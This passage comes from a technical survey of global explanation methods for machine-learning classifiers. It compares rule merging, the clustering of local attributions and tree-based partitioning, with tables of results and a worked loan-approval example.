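| Adult, neural network | 0.912 (5) | 0.908 (28) | 0.917 (1,068) | 0.929 (100) | 0.880 |
| Adult, random forest | 0.902 (10) | 0.935 (26) | 0.959 (926) | 0.944 (107) | 0.876 |
| Adult, support vector machine | 0.865 (10) | 0.854 (24) | 0.875 (2,956) | 0.848 (95) | 0.854 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.759 (3) | 0.780 (30) | 0.789 (1,014) | 0.821 (69) | 0.627 |
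| COMPAS, random forest | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) | 0.906 (452) | 0.908 (53) | 0.658 |
| COMPAS, support vector machine | 0.860 (6) | 0.850 (30) | 0.875 (824) | 0.858 (70) | 0.696 |
| Diva, random forest | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) | 0.853 (976) | 0.850 (221) | 0.794 |
| German, random forest | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) | 0.830 (76) | 0.773 (18) | 0.766 |

Merging helps, since GLocalX has higher fidelity than the unmerged rules in all eight cases. GLocalX also uses fewer rules than the surrogates, but the full tree is more faithful than GLocalX in seven cases and the shallow tree in four. Setzu and colleagues set the number of GLocalX rules below that of the smallest competitor and did not restrict any surrogate to the same size. The results therefore don't show whether starting from local explanations is better than fitting five or ten rules directly to the predictions.

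Keeping more rules often made the description worse. For the neural network on Adult, fidelity was 0.872 with 53 rules and 0.911 with 10. Setzu and colleagues suspect that some rules did well on a single batch and stayed in the set even though they did poorly elsewhere.

The method also works with artificial inputs instead of real data, drawn from an estimate of the feature distribution. Using them lowered fidelity by at most about three percentage points.

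Their example, six rules for the random forest on COMPAS, is harder to read than its size suggests. Three of the rules are special cases of others with the same class. The class labels may also be swapped, because a man under 45 with at least four prior offences is classified as "non-recidivous", while a short time in prison leads to "recidivous". The accompanying statistics give an average of 9.89 prior offences for people covered by the "recidivous" rules, yet two of the three rules printed under that label require fewer than four.

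### Better local rules instead of merging

Using all local rules without merging them can work reasonably well. In *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, Amoukou and Brunel (2021) first find a minimal set of features whose values keep the prediction the same with a probability of at least 0.9. They then extend these values to intervals, forming the largest box in which this remains true at every point. An anchor only has to reach its threshold on average over its region, so it may be usually wrong in a small part of that region.

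Global-SR combines all the rules found on training data into one model. In a test on hourly demand for rental bicycles, the output was numerical, so each rule predicted the average of the training examples it covered. The rules used 4.5 features on average and applied to 78% of the test data. Global-SR had a mean absolute error of 29 rentals, compared with 25 for the random forest.

Amoukou and Brunel took 100 inputs from each of three data sets, made 50 slightly altered copies of each input, and counted the different rules they obtained per input. Anchors gave between 7 and 14 on average, and their own method gave between 1.1 and 1.5. On COMPAS, anchors gave about seven different rules even when the input did not change, because the search relies on random sampling, so a description made by merging anchors can also depend on chance.

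Describing an ensemble of decision trees with rules does not require local explanations. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, collect the branches of all the trees as candidate rules and use a logic solver to select a set that meets the user's requirements. The conditions in each selected rule occur together in the model, but the set only approximates how the trees vote.

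### CFIRE: from a predicted class to a few boxes

Müller and colleagues start from the partition of a sample X by predicted class. They look for a description of each class c that applies to every input in X_c and to no other input in X. Each description consists of boxes joined by "or", where a box restricts some features to intervals and leaves the others free. Such a formula is called a disjunctive normal form, and each box is one of its terms. They try to use as few boxes as possible.

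We can easily check whether one box is enough by finding the smallest box around X_c and seeing whether any other input lies inside it. With two boxes, we must decide which inputs go into which box, and each additional input doubles the number of ways to divide them. Checking whether a proposed set of k boxes works is quick, so deciding whether k boxes are enough is in NP. For binary features, a box is a conjunction of feature values, so the problem is to decide whether a formula with k conjunctions can be true of every string in one set and of none in another. Pitt and Valiant (1988) showed that this is NP-complete even for k = 2.

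CFIRE is a heuristic for this problem. For every input in X_c, it computes an attribution, divides the values by the sum of their absolute values, and marks the features whose share exceeds 0.01 as important. For the loan classifier, using the Shapley values computed earlier, all three features are important for 110 and 001. Only I and G are important for 111 and 011, where S received zero.

The algorithm then looks for features that are important together. An input supports a feature set if every feature in the set is important for that input. A feature set is frequent if the share of inputs in X_c that support it reaches a threshold, which was 1% in the experiments. It is closed if adding any other feature would reduce the number of inputs that support it. In the loan example, all seven nonempty feature sets are frequent, but only two are closed: {I, G}, which all four approved inputs support,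 and {S, I, G}, which two support. The set {S} is not closed because I and G are important wherever S is.

For each closed set, CFIRE draws the smallest box around the supporting inputs, using only the features in the set. If the box also contains inputs from other classes, CFIRE fits a decision tree to separate them and uses the tree's branches as smaller boxes. The tree has at most seven levels, and CFIRE allows a few errors to keep it simple.

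Both boxes in the loan example initially contain all eight inputs. For {I, G}, the only error-free box with approved inputs is "I = 1 and G = 1", because I and G alone cannot distinguish 110 from 010 or 001 from 101. For {S, I, G}, the tree must separate 110 and 001 from the four denied inputs. A standard tree will not split on S first, because one third of the inputs on each side would be approved, the same share as before the split. If it splits on I first, it finds the boxes "S = 1 and I = 1" and "S = 0, I = 0 and G = 1".

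Finally, CFIRE selects boxes greedily, each time adding the one that covers the most inputs in X_c not yet covered. If we allow only error-free boxes, it needs all three:

- S = 1 and I = 1
- I = 1 and G = 1
- S = 0, I = 0 and G = 1

This description of approval is correct for all eight inputs. But it uses three rules when two would be enough, and the role of employment is harder to see.

### CEGA and the direction of a rule

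The restriction to closed sets matters because a frequent set of k features has 2^k frequent subsets. CEGA, an earlier method by Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2022), instead limits the size of the sets, by default to three features. Its boxes then leave every other feature unrestricted, which Müller and colleagues blame for its low accuracy in their tests.

CEGA also finds feature sets that are often important together, but then searches for associations between feature values and classes. It can return discriminative rules, such as "if the income is high, approve", or characteristic rules, such as "if approved, the income is high". For the loan classifier, both rules hold in three cases out of four, but in general a rule and its converse can hold at different rates. For example, the rule "if S = 1 and I = 1, approve" is always right, but only half of the approved applicants have both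 properties.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) argues that characteristic rules, though longer than discriminative rules, are often more useful to a reader because they list what the members of a class have in common. Such rules work well when the members share many properties. But the approved applicants have no feature value in common, so every characteristic rule that names a single value has exceptions.

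### A test on 700 neural networks

Müller and colleagues trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 data sets. Seven of the data sets had two classes, and the other seven had three to nine. They used many networks per data set because equally accurate networks can reach the same predictions in different ways, and some are harder to describe. For each network, they ran CFIRE with three attribution methods and kept the rules that agreed best with the network on X. The effects of this choice are discussed later, with the question of whether the rules show the network's reasons.

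A description counted as adequate if its precision was above chance and it had at least one rule for each class. CFIRE failed to produce an adequate description for 13 of the 700 networks. Anchors failed for 564 when limited to the same number of rules as CFIRE, and for 65 when allowed as many as necessary, which was on average 2.2 times the number CFIRE used. CEGA handles only two classes, and its descriptions were adequate for fewer than a tenth of the 350 networks it could be used on.

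The individual anchors were better than these counts suggest. On the iris data, the limited set of anchors had an average precision of 0.94, but for every network it left at least one of the three species without a rule. The 65 failures of the unlimited anchors came from only two data sets, 50 from diggle (every network) and 15 from btsc.

The results are closer on rule quality. The table gives F1 scores for the five data sets on which CFIRE did worst and three on which it beat the unlimited anchors, with the average number of rules in brackets. The F1 score falls when rules are wrong and when they leave inputs uncovered.

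| Data set | Inputs in X | CFIRE | Unlimited anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| autouniv | 140 | 0.41 (25) | 0.54 (44) |
| vehicle | 170 | 0.55 (19) | 0.61 (37) |
| wine | 36 | 0.66 (4) | 0.87 (10) |
| ionosphere | 71 | 0.75 (5) | 0.81 (16) |
| spf (faults in steel plates) | 389 | 0.76 (18) | 0.84 (70) |
| diggle | 124 | 0.85 (10) | 0.71 (17) |
| spambase | 921 | 0.87 (9) | 0.76 (22) |
| beans | 1,050 | 0.91 (35) | 0.87 (64) |

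The unlimited anchors had the higher F1 score on eight of the 14 data sets. CFIRE's weakest results are on autouniv, where the networks themselves were right only 42% of the time. On wine, by contrast, CFIRE's precision was 0.85, so its much lower F1 score suggests that many test inputs fell outside its boxes. The boxes never extend beyond the inputs CFIRE was given, and for wine it was given 36. Müller and colleagues consider coverage a weakness when there are more than two classes, and suggest generating more inputs and querying the network on them.

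CFIRE was also much faster on large data sets. On spambase, which has 57 features, it extracted its rules in about three minutes, while anchors took over two hours.

Unlike the GLocalX experiments, the test includes no surrogate fitted directly to the predictions. This omission matters more because CFIRE itself fits decision trees to the predicted classes when its first boxes contain errors. We can't tell from these results how much the attributions add to what such a tree would find by itself.

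### Rules for a language model that acts as a judge

A rule for tabular data can use the table's existing feature names, but for images and texts, someone first has to find suitable concepts. *GLARE* (2026), for example, lets users ask questions about an image classifier whose classes are described by combinations of objects, again joined by "or".

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that judge whether a text is harmful. Its local method, CLoVE, gives reasons for and against each decision. For example, one judge wrongly classified a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. CLoVE lists the mention of cutting off heads and the distressing imagery as reasons for this decision, and the culinary context and the genuine question as reasons against it.

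CLoVE finds these concepts by prompting a second language model for arguments in favour of each possible decision. It then uses LIME to find the words that influenced the judge most. Another prompt checks whether those words support each concept, and CLoVE drops the concepts they don't support. This gives some protection against invented reasons, but the check itself depends on a language model.

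The global method, GloVE, turns all the local explanations into a graph. Each concept is a node, and links connect the concepts for a decision to the concepts against it in the same explanation. GloVE repeatedly takes a group of similar concepts and uses a language model to propose common labels. A separate tool, FactReasoner, estimates the probability that each concept implies each label. GloVE selects the label that the most concepts imply with a probability above a threshold t, and merges those concepts into it.

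Gajcin and colleagues prove that every link between the original concepts is preserved between the merged ones, but merging can also add links that the original concepts did not have. Suppose one text was harmful because of a weapon despite a video game, and another because of a threat despite a joke. If GloVE merges "weapon" and "threat" into "violence", the new concept is linked to both games and jokes, so the rule also covers a threat in a game, which neither explanation mentioned. Their lower bound on how well the final labels follow from the original concepts is also multiplied by t in each round, so with t = 0.9 it falls to about 59% of its initial value after five rounds.

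The final rules have the form "harmful if u, despite v₁, v₂ or others". Such a rule applies only if a text contains u and at least one of the opposing concepts v. For example, the rule "harmful if violent, despite a fictional setting or a joke", taken literally, does not apply to a violent text with no mitigating feature. Only a concept without links gets a rule that needs no opposing concept.

Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE with two judges, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, on seven data sets. They compared it with GELPE, which fits a decision tree to locally important words. For Granite Guardian, GloVE was more faithful on six data sets and equal on the seventh. For Llama Guard, GELPE agreed with the judge more often on five data sets, though its F1 scores were very low on some of them, down to 0.08. High agreement can be misleading because a description that always predicts "harmful"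 agrees with the judge most of the time on a data set of mostly harmful texts.

XSTest is more informative because it was designed to reveal judges that reject harmless questions. GloVE's rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 74% of XSTest prompts and with Llama Guard on 60%. In a study with 18 colleagues, readers of GloVE rules correctly predicted a judge's decision for 60% of XSTest prompts, compared with 58% for readers of GELPE rules. The difference was not significant. Gajcin et al. conclude that participants struggled to understand the rules. The low score may also be due to errors in the rules, since even someone who applied them perfectly would often have been wrong.

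### Overlapping rules and inputs without a rule

Merged rules for different classes often overlap, although the classifier's decision regions do not. In one of CFIRE's printed examples, the rules predict that a person did not donate blood in a certain period if the total amount given so far is between 250 and 4,250, and that the person did donate if the last donation was one to four months ago and the total is between 1,250 and 8,500. A person who has given 2,000 in total and last donated three months ago satisfies both rules.

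CFIRE, GLocalX and Global-SR all settle such conflicts by using the rule that performs best on its own, so the effect of each rule depends on the others. Suppose a description of the loan classifier contains "if I = 1, approve", with a precision of 3/4, and "if S = 0 and G = 0, deny", with a precision of 1. Both apply to 010, and the tie-break correctly chooses denial. But someone who reads only the rules for approval will expect 010 to be approved. To understand the rules for one class, a reader therefore also needs the rules for the other classes and the precision of each rule. The tie-break can also choose the wrong class, because a rule that is more accurate overall may be less accurate where the two overlap.

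Some inputs satisfy no rule. GLocalX assigns them to the majority class, which can raise fidelity without explaining anything. For example, the earlier description "approve exactly when S = 1 and I = 1" gets six inputs right, but its single rule covers only two of them. The other four are right only because everyone the rule doesn't cover is counted as a denial, which also hides that two approved applicants have no rule. Reporting coverage alongside fidelity, as Amoukou and Brunel do for Global-SR, makes such gaps visible.

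Overlaps and gaps disappear if every rule uses the same features. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) looks for one small set of features for the whole feature space, so that each combination of their values defines a cell. But a feature needed anywhere in the space then has to appear in every cell. For the loan classifier, no two features determine the class, so an exact description of this kind needs all three and is the same as the original table of eight inputs.

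## Grouping inputs whose explanations are alike

Methods that merge rules look for feature values that the inputs of a class have in common. Another approach is to group inputs that have similar explanations and describe each group. The argument for this is that a single description suits a region only if the classifier treats all the inputs in it alike, and inputs of the same class are not always treated alike. The loan classifier, for example, has two routes to approval. If local explanations reflect these routes, clustering the explanations will separate the routes, even if nobody knows beforehand which feature distinguishes them.

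*A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) uses simulated data in which one class has two built-in subgroups. A clustering algorithm recovered both from the SHAP values of a neural network, and the same grouping fitted the SHAP values of two other classifiers.

Clustering the inputs can miss such groups. *Regional Explanations* uses a function of six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The function equals X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is zero or negative, and X₃ + X₄ otherwise. Because the features all vary equally, clustering the inputs is no more likely to divide them by X₆ than by X₁. The halves are much easier to tell apart by their explanations, since X₁ and X₂ matter in one half and X₃ and X₄ in the other.

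### The two routes to approval

Let a_i be the attribution vector of input i, m the mean of all the vectors, and m_k the mean of the n_k vectors in group k. The squared scatter of the attributions then has two parts:

Σ_i ‖a_i − m‖² = Σ_k Σ_{i in k} ‖a_i − m_k‖² + Σ_k n_k ‖m_k − m‖²,

or total = within groups + between groups. The within-group part is the squared error we make by using a group's mean to describe each of its members, so it measures aggregation bias. The total is the same for every grouping, so tighter groups also have more distinct means.

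For the four approved inputs, m is (1/8, 3/16, 3/16) and the total scatter is 0.406. There are three ways to divide the inputs into pairs:

| Groups | Scatter within groups | Share of the total removed |
|---|---|---|
| {110, 111} and {011, 001} | 0.125 | 69% |
| {110, 001} and {111, 011} | 0.313 | 23% |
| {110, 011} and {111, 001} | 0.375 | 8% |

The first pairing is also better than any division into one applicant and three, which leaves at least 0.208. The first pairing's group means are (1/8, 3/8, 0) and (1/8, 0, 3/8), so income has the largest mean in the first group and the guarantor has the largest in the second. Both members of the first group have S = 1 and I = 1, and both members of the second have S = 0 and G = 1, which are the two rules for approval.

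The grouping removes 69% of the scatter, but a random division into pairs removes a third on average, and four groups of one would remove all of it. Some values also still cancel in the means. G averages zero in the first group because it receives −1/8 at 110 and 1/8 at 111. S has the same mean in both groups, although the applicants in one are salaried and those in the other are not. A reader therefore needs the shared feature values as well as the means.

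### A tree of explanations

The most direct method computes all the local explanations, clusters them and averages each cluster. However, an average of several local models may not fit the classifier well anywhere. MAME, which Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, introduced, forms the groups while it fits the explanations. Each input x_i has a linear model with coefficients θ_i, as in LIME, and MAME minimises

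Σ_i [ E_i(θ_i) + α_i ‖θ_i‖₁ ] + β Σ_{i<j} w_ij ‖θ_i − θ_j‖.

Here E_i is the weighted squared difference between the linear model and the classifier on altered copies of x_i. The term with α_i keeps the number of nonzero coefficients small. The last term penalises differences between the explanations of inputs the user has linked with a positive weight w_ij.

With β = 0, every input keeps its own LIME explanation. As β grows, linked explanations become more similar, and MAME merges them once they are practically identical. Eventually a single explanation remains. The merges form a tree, with single inputs as leaves, groups of inputs above them and the whole data set at the root. MAME then refits one explanation per group to the classifier's outputs. A reader can choose the level of the tree with as many groups as she is willing to study.

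Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues compared MAME with a two-step version that clusters finished LIME explanations without using the classifier again. They measured how well the explanations predicted changes in the classifier's output, averaging over all levels of the tree. Across five data sets, MAME's error was 2% lower for random forests and 8% lower for neural networks.

The difference was much larger in a study with 30 data scientists, ten for each of three methods. Each participant saw four groups for a credit classifier, matched ten loan applications to them, and guessed the classifier's predicted repayment probability. With MAME, participants chose the correct group 7.5 times out of ten on average, and their probability guesses had a mean squared error of 0.033. With the two-step version, they chose correctly 0.7 times, and the error was 0.109. Random guessing among the four groups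 would be right 2.5 times, so the two-step descriptions seem to have misled people. Explanations chosen by submodular pick did little better, with 2.9 correct choices and an error of 0.11.

MAME's groups also depend on the links. In most of their experiments, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues sorted the inputs by the classifier's output and linked only neighbours in this order, so every group consisted of consecutive inputs. All approved loan applicants have the same output, which makes their order arbitrary. If the order is 110, 011, 111, 001, MAME cannot group 110 and 111 without including 011. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that users must choose the links carefully.

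However, links let users add their own knowledge. In a study of pump failures in 2,500 oil wells, MAME first found two groups with the same type of pump but different manufacturers. The researchers then linked the wells according to four known groups of similar manufacturers. An expert judged that MAME's four groups matched this division completely, while the two-step version mixed the manufacturers despite having the same links.

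### Finding the group of a new input

Inputs with similar explanations can lie far apart in the feature space, so a group may have no boundary that a reader can recognise. MAME gives a new input the explanation of its nearest training example. This is easy to compute, but a reader who has only the group descriptions cannot do it.

GIME, from Gao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, learns where each explanation applies. The user chooses the number of explanations, K, and each explanation has a direction φ_k in the feature space. Its weight at input x is

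p_k(x) = exp(τ φ_k · x/‖x‖) / Σ_l exp(τ φ_l · x/‖x‖),

where τ controls how sharply one explanation gives way to another. An explanation thus gets the most weight at inputs that point in a similar direction. The entries of φ_k show which features define the group, and many of them can be zero. GIME starts from clusters of inputs and repeats two steps. It first holds the explanations fixed and moves the regions so that each input gives more weight to the explanations that fit it. Then it holds the regions fixed and refits the explanations.

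For a model of car fuel consumption, GIME found one group of Japanese cars, one of European cars and two of American cars. The two American groups differed in their number of cylinders. The number of cylinders influenced the prediction in the Japanese group and one of the American groups, but hardly at all in the European group and the other American group.

Gao and colleagues also tested two simpler methods. One clusters finished explanations and averages them, and the other clusters the inputs and then fits an explanation to each cluster. The table shows prediction fidelity for a language model on three text data sets and the error in reproducing a regression model's output on three tabular data sets. All results are for altered copies of test inputs.

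| Data set | Measure | Cluster explanations | Cluster inputs | GIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | fidelity (higher is better) | 0.739 | 0.630 | 0.774 |
| Subjectivity | fidelity | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.768 |
| 20 Newsgroups | fidelity | 0.770 | 0.686 | 0.808 |
| AutoMPG | error (lower is better) | 0.368 | 0.157 | 0.127 |
| Wine Quality | error | 0.346 | 0.283 | 0.236 |
| Communities | error | 0.515 | 0.288 | 0.240 |

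Clustering explanations was clearly better for text, but clustering inputs was better for all three tables. This counts against the claim that explanations alone show where to draw the groups, possibly because the test also requires a method to find the right group for each new input. If two groups of explanations overlap in the feature space, the group centre nearest to an input will often be the wrong one. GIME, which learns the explanations and their regions together, did best on all six data sets.

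GIME also did better in a small user study, in which five people matched reviews to explanations and predicted the language model's output. They found the right explanation in 92% of cases with GIME, compared with 76% for the best alternative. With five reviews each, they gave only 25 answers per method, so the difference is four answers.

*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) uses boxes, which give clearer boundaries than a direction in a space with thousands of words. The algorithm computes an explanation at every corner of a box by finding the nearest point on the decision boundary and fitting a linear model to the classifier there. If the explanations at the corners differ by more than a tolerance ε, it halves the box and examines both halves. Afterwards, it merges boxes whose explanations agree within ε, so a region can consist of several boxes that share one explanation.

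Their map of a heart disease classifier uses age, cholesterol and an ECG result, and has four regions made of eight boxes. Age has 45% of the weight in one region and 21% in another. A doctor can look up a patient directly, but the printed boxes leave gaps. For instance, no box includes a 50-year-old with a cholesterol value of 400.

On two medical data sets, maps with four regions had a prediction fidelity of 0.86 and 0.88, while four explanations chosen by submodular pick reached only 0.49 and 0.56. But the maps took about 60 numbers to write down, compared with 12 for the four explanations. Chowdhury and colleagues consider the maps most suitable for data with few features. Computation is also a problem, because the number of corners in a box grows from eight with three features to over a million with twenty.

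In a study with ten students, readers of the maps were 46% more accurate than readers of if-then rules at naming the features that mattered in a given region. Readers of the rules were 8.5% more accurate at predicting the class. The correct answers about features came from LIME, so this part of the study tested agreement with another local explanation method.

One can also fit a decision tree to the groups after forming them. *Regional Explanations* does this for its six-feature function, and the tree first splits on the sign of X₆, the correct boundary. For the approved loan applicants, one split on S separates the two groups without error.

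### Errors that come with the local explanations

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that readers should treat MAME's groups with caution if the local method is inaccurate. The loan classifier's Shapley values contain such an error, since they give weight to a salaried applicant's guarantor because the reference includes unsalaried applicants.

*CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by recomputing the explanations inside each group. The algorithm starts with k random inputs as centres and assigns every other input to the nearest centre in the feature space. It then computes each input's explanation, using only inputs from that input's group as the reference, and measures the average within-group scatter. Next, it adds or removes centres to reduce the scatter. New groups require new explanations, so the algorithm repeats these steps until the scatter stops falling.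 It restarts several times from different centres.

If the centres for the loan classifier are 110 and 010, the two groups are the salaried and the unsalaried applicants. With only salaried applicants as the reference, S and G receive zero, which removes the false contribution of the guarantor, and I receives 1/2 or −1/2, depending on whether the income is high. Because these signed values cancel, one has to average their absolute values.

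The group also has to include applicants whom the classifier denies. If it contains only 110 and 111, swapping values between its members never changes the class, so every feature receives zero. Recomputing can therefore remove the information we want when each group lies within one predicted class.

Meng and colleagues tested CohEx on synthetic patient data, hourly bicycle rentals and handwritten digits, with four groups in each case. To check whether a group's explanation depended on the model's behaviour elsewhere, they replaced some of its outputs outside the group with random values and explained the group again. They also ran each method several times and compared the groupings, where 100% means that all runs agree and 0% is the level expected by chance. The results for bicycle rentals, with SHAP as the local method, were:

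| Method | Scatter within groups | Change caused by outputs outside the group | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE (clusters explanations only) | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID (splits the feature space with a tree) | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| CohEx without recomputation | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

The values in the first column are not quite comparable, because CohEx changes the attributions whose scatter is being measured. In a group where the output hardly varies, all recomputed attributions are small, so their scatter is small too. The second column is better evidence that recomputing keeps out the influence of other regions, as intended.

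For the synthetic patients, the ranking of the grouping methods depended on the local explanation method. With LIME, only CohEx found a group in which family history mattered more than age. With SHAP, CohEx had a scatter of 0.009 within groups, while VINE and REPID had almost none. Meng and colleagues explain that the original SHAP values were easy to divide almost perfectly, but that some of the resulting groups had the same explanation. Recomputing also doesn't change explanations that use no reference data, such as plain gradients.

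*Regional Explanations* replaces the attributions altogether. Its method, R-LOCO, measures how much the prediction error grows when a feature is missing. If the aim is to reproduce the output f(x), the importance of feature j at x is

Δ_j(x) = (f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x))²,

where f₋ⱼ(x) is the expected output given all the other features. R-LOCO clusters the vectors of these importances and gives every member of a group the group's mean.

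For the loan classifier, Δ_j is 1/4 if changing feature j alone changes the class, and zero otherwise. For every salaried applicant, approved or denied, I has an importance of 1/4 and G has zero. For every unsalaried applicant, these two values are swapped. The best division of all eight inputs into two groups therefore separates salaried from unsalaried applicants, with mean importances of (1/8, 1/4, 0) and (1/8, 0, 1/4). The Shapley value of having a guarantor, by contrast, can be nonzero even when the applicant has a salary.

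*Regional Explanations* also proves a more general result for functions that are linear within each of several boxes. If a group lies entirely inside one box, the importance of any feature not used to define the boxes depends only on the linear function in that box. If some members come from other boxes, the error grows in proportion to their share. In tests on functions with known answers, R-LOCO identified the relevant features more often than SHAP and LIME did.

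*Regional Explanations* tested each method on a real diabetes data set by setting the features it ranked highest to zero and measuring how much predictive performance fell. Performance fell more with R-LOCO's rankings than with those of the other methods. Simply averaging SHAP values within clusters was no better than using ordinary SHAP values.

However, R-LOCO's printed formula assigns a new input to the group with the smallest sum of distances from the input to its members. This sum grows with the number of members, so the formula can choose a small group over a larger one that is closer. Using the average distance would avoid this.

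Squaring the errors also removes their direction. *Regional Explanations* gives the example of a function that equals X₂ when X₁ is zero or positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. The squared importance of both features is X₂² on either side, so clustering cannot separate the two sides. The paper proposes adding the signed differences f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x) to the vector. But both signed differences equal f(x) here, and X₂² equals f(x)², so the longer vector still depends only on the output. For example, the inputs (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) lie on opposite sides but have the same vector, because the output is −0.5 for both. Local slopes would separate them, since the slope with respect to X₂ is −1 on one side and 1 on the other.

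### The distance and the number of groups

All these methods need a measure of distance between explanations or inputs, and another reasonable measure may give different groups. The two groups of approved applicants are fairly robust to this choice, remaining the best division until differences in S count more than twice as much as differences in I and G. Beyond that point, the best division puts together 110 and 001, the two applicants for whom employment was decisive.

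The number of groups is harder to choose. Minimising scatter doesn't work, because adding groups can always reduce it further. Prediction fidelity on new inputs is a better guide. On 20 Newsgroups, GIME's fidelity rose with the number of explanations up to about 15 and then slowly fell. On the six-feature function, R-LOCO's accuracy was almost the same with anything from two to twenty groups.

Another common criterion is the silhouette score, which compares each item's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) uses it to group local models of car fuel consumption and obtains three groups. Gao and colleagues had used four for the same data, though with a different model.

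A procedure can also find groups where there are none. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) clusters fitted models, instead of inputs, by their attributions. With the real labels, SHAP gave more groups than LIME in 81 of 100 splits of the data. The procedure still found two groups on average when the labels were shuffled. Repeating an analysis with shuffled labels is therefore a useful check on any grouping that involves training a model.

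*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* guards against accidental groups in another way. It makes small random changes to the outcomes, refits the local models and clusters them again, repeating this 100 times. It then forms the final groups from cars that repeatedly end up together. CohEx has no such step, and Meng and colleagues list the instability of its groups as a limitation. They attribute it to the trial and error in choosing centres and recomputing explanations. REPID, which splits the feature space with a tree, produced the same groups for the bicycle data in every run.

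## Splitting the feature space until local effects agree

Splitting the feature space with a tree defines each region by readable conditions, such as "the applicant is salaried", so anyone can tell which region a new input falls in.

Average effects mislead when features interact, as employment does with income and the guarantor. If we split on the features responsible, the effect becomes nearly the same for all inputs in a region, so the average describes each of them well. The tree's conditions also show which features cause the differences.

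### Individual curves and their average

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the output for one input changes as we vary one feature and keep the others fixed. The average of these curves over all inputs is the feature's partial dependence. For the loan classifier, the curves for income have only two points each:

| Applicant | Output if I = 0 | Output if I = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
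| Salaried | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsalaried with a guarantor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsalaried without a guarantor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

A high income raises the output by 1/2 on average, but not by 1/2 for any individual applicant. The partial dependence on employment is flat at 1/2, even though getting a salary turns a denial into an approval for a quarter of the applicants and an approval into a denial for another quarter.

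These are examples of aggregation bias. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) illustrates it with a function in which the slope of x₂ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x₁ and x₃. The four slopes are equally common, so the average slope is 4, which is wrong for every input. Plotting all the ICE curves shows that the effects differ, but not which features make them differ.

### Choosing a split

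*Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning* (Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka, 2018) introduced GIRP, an early method of this kind, which grows a tree from a table of many inputs' attributions. At each step, GIRP chooses the split whose two sides differ most in the average attribution of the feature being split on. This criterion finds features with a strong effect of their own, but it can miss a feature that matters only through interactions. In the loan classifier, the average Shapley value of income is 1/4 among applicants with a high income and −1/4 among the rest, a difference of 1/2. Splitting on the guarantor gives the same difference. For employment, the average is zero on both sides, so GIRP would choose it last.

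REPID compares whole curves instead. It first subtracts each ICE curve's mean, because the outputs for two applicants can differ and still change with a feature in the same way. This makes the two flat curves in the table identical. It then adds up the squared distances between the centred curves in a region and their average, over all inputs and all points of the curves, and chooses the split that minimises the total for the two new regions.

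The squared distances depend only on interactions. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, show this with the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂, where every feature averages zero. For a given input, the ICE curve of x₁ includes the constant x₂ + x₃. Centring removes this constant and leaves x₁ + x₁x₂. The average of the centred curves is x₁, and subtracting it leaves only the interaction, x₁x₂.

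VINE, one of the methods compared with CohEx, clusters ICE curves by their slopes and then looks for a condition that describes each cluster. On the function with four slopes, Herbinger and colleagues found that two clusters separated the inputs sensibly by x₃. When they asked for five clusters, VINE merged them into three, two of which still contained curves of clearly different shapes. VINE looks for each cluster's condition separately, so the conditions can overlap, whereas REPID's regions cannot because they are the leaves of a single tree.

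However, REPID handles one feature at a time and never splits on that feature. For income and for the guarantor, it would split the loan applicants by employment. For employment, it needs to split by both income and the guarantor, which gives four regions instead of two. A reader would therefore need two different partitions to understand three features.

### One partition for several features

GADGET, the method of the 2023 paper, builds one tree for several features of interest. Let h_ij(v) be the effect of feature j for input i when the feature has the value v, for example the height of a centred ICE curve. For a region A, the loss at this value is

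L_j(A, v) = Σ_{i in A} [ h_ij(v) − h̄_Aj(v) ]²,

where h̄_Aj(v) is the average effect in the region. GADGET adds these losses over a grid of values v and over all features of interest, and chooses the split with the smallest total. A feature of interest can also serve as a splitting feature, in which case the grid and the centring adjust to the new region.

We calculate this loss for the loan classifier over all eight inputs. Half of the centred income curves rise from −1/2 to 1/2 and half are flat, so each lies 1/4 away from the average at both points. The loss for income is 8 × 2 × 1/16 = 1, and the loss for the guarantor is also 1. For employment, four curves lie 1/2 away from the flat average at both points, which gives 4 × 2 × 1/4 = 2. The total before any split is 4.

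| Split on | Difference in the feature's average attribution (GIRP) | Loss after the split (GADGET) |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 |
| I | 1/2 | 2 |
| G | 1/2 | 2 |

GADGET splits on employment and can then stop, because approval depends on I alone among salaried applicants and on G alone among unsalaried applicants. This is the simplest description of the classifier, and GADGET reaches it by splitting on the feature that GIRP's criterion ranks last.

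Herbinger and colleagues prove two results about this loss. First, it depends only on interactions with feature j if the local effects contain only the feature's main effect and its interactions. Centred ICE curves, Shapley values and the slopes of the output all meet this condition.

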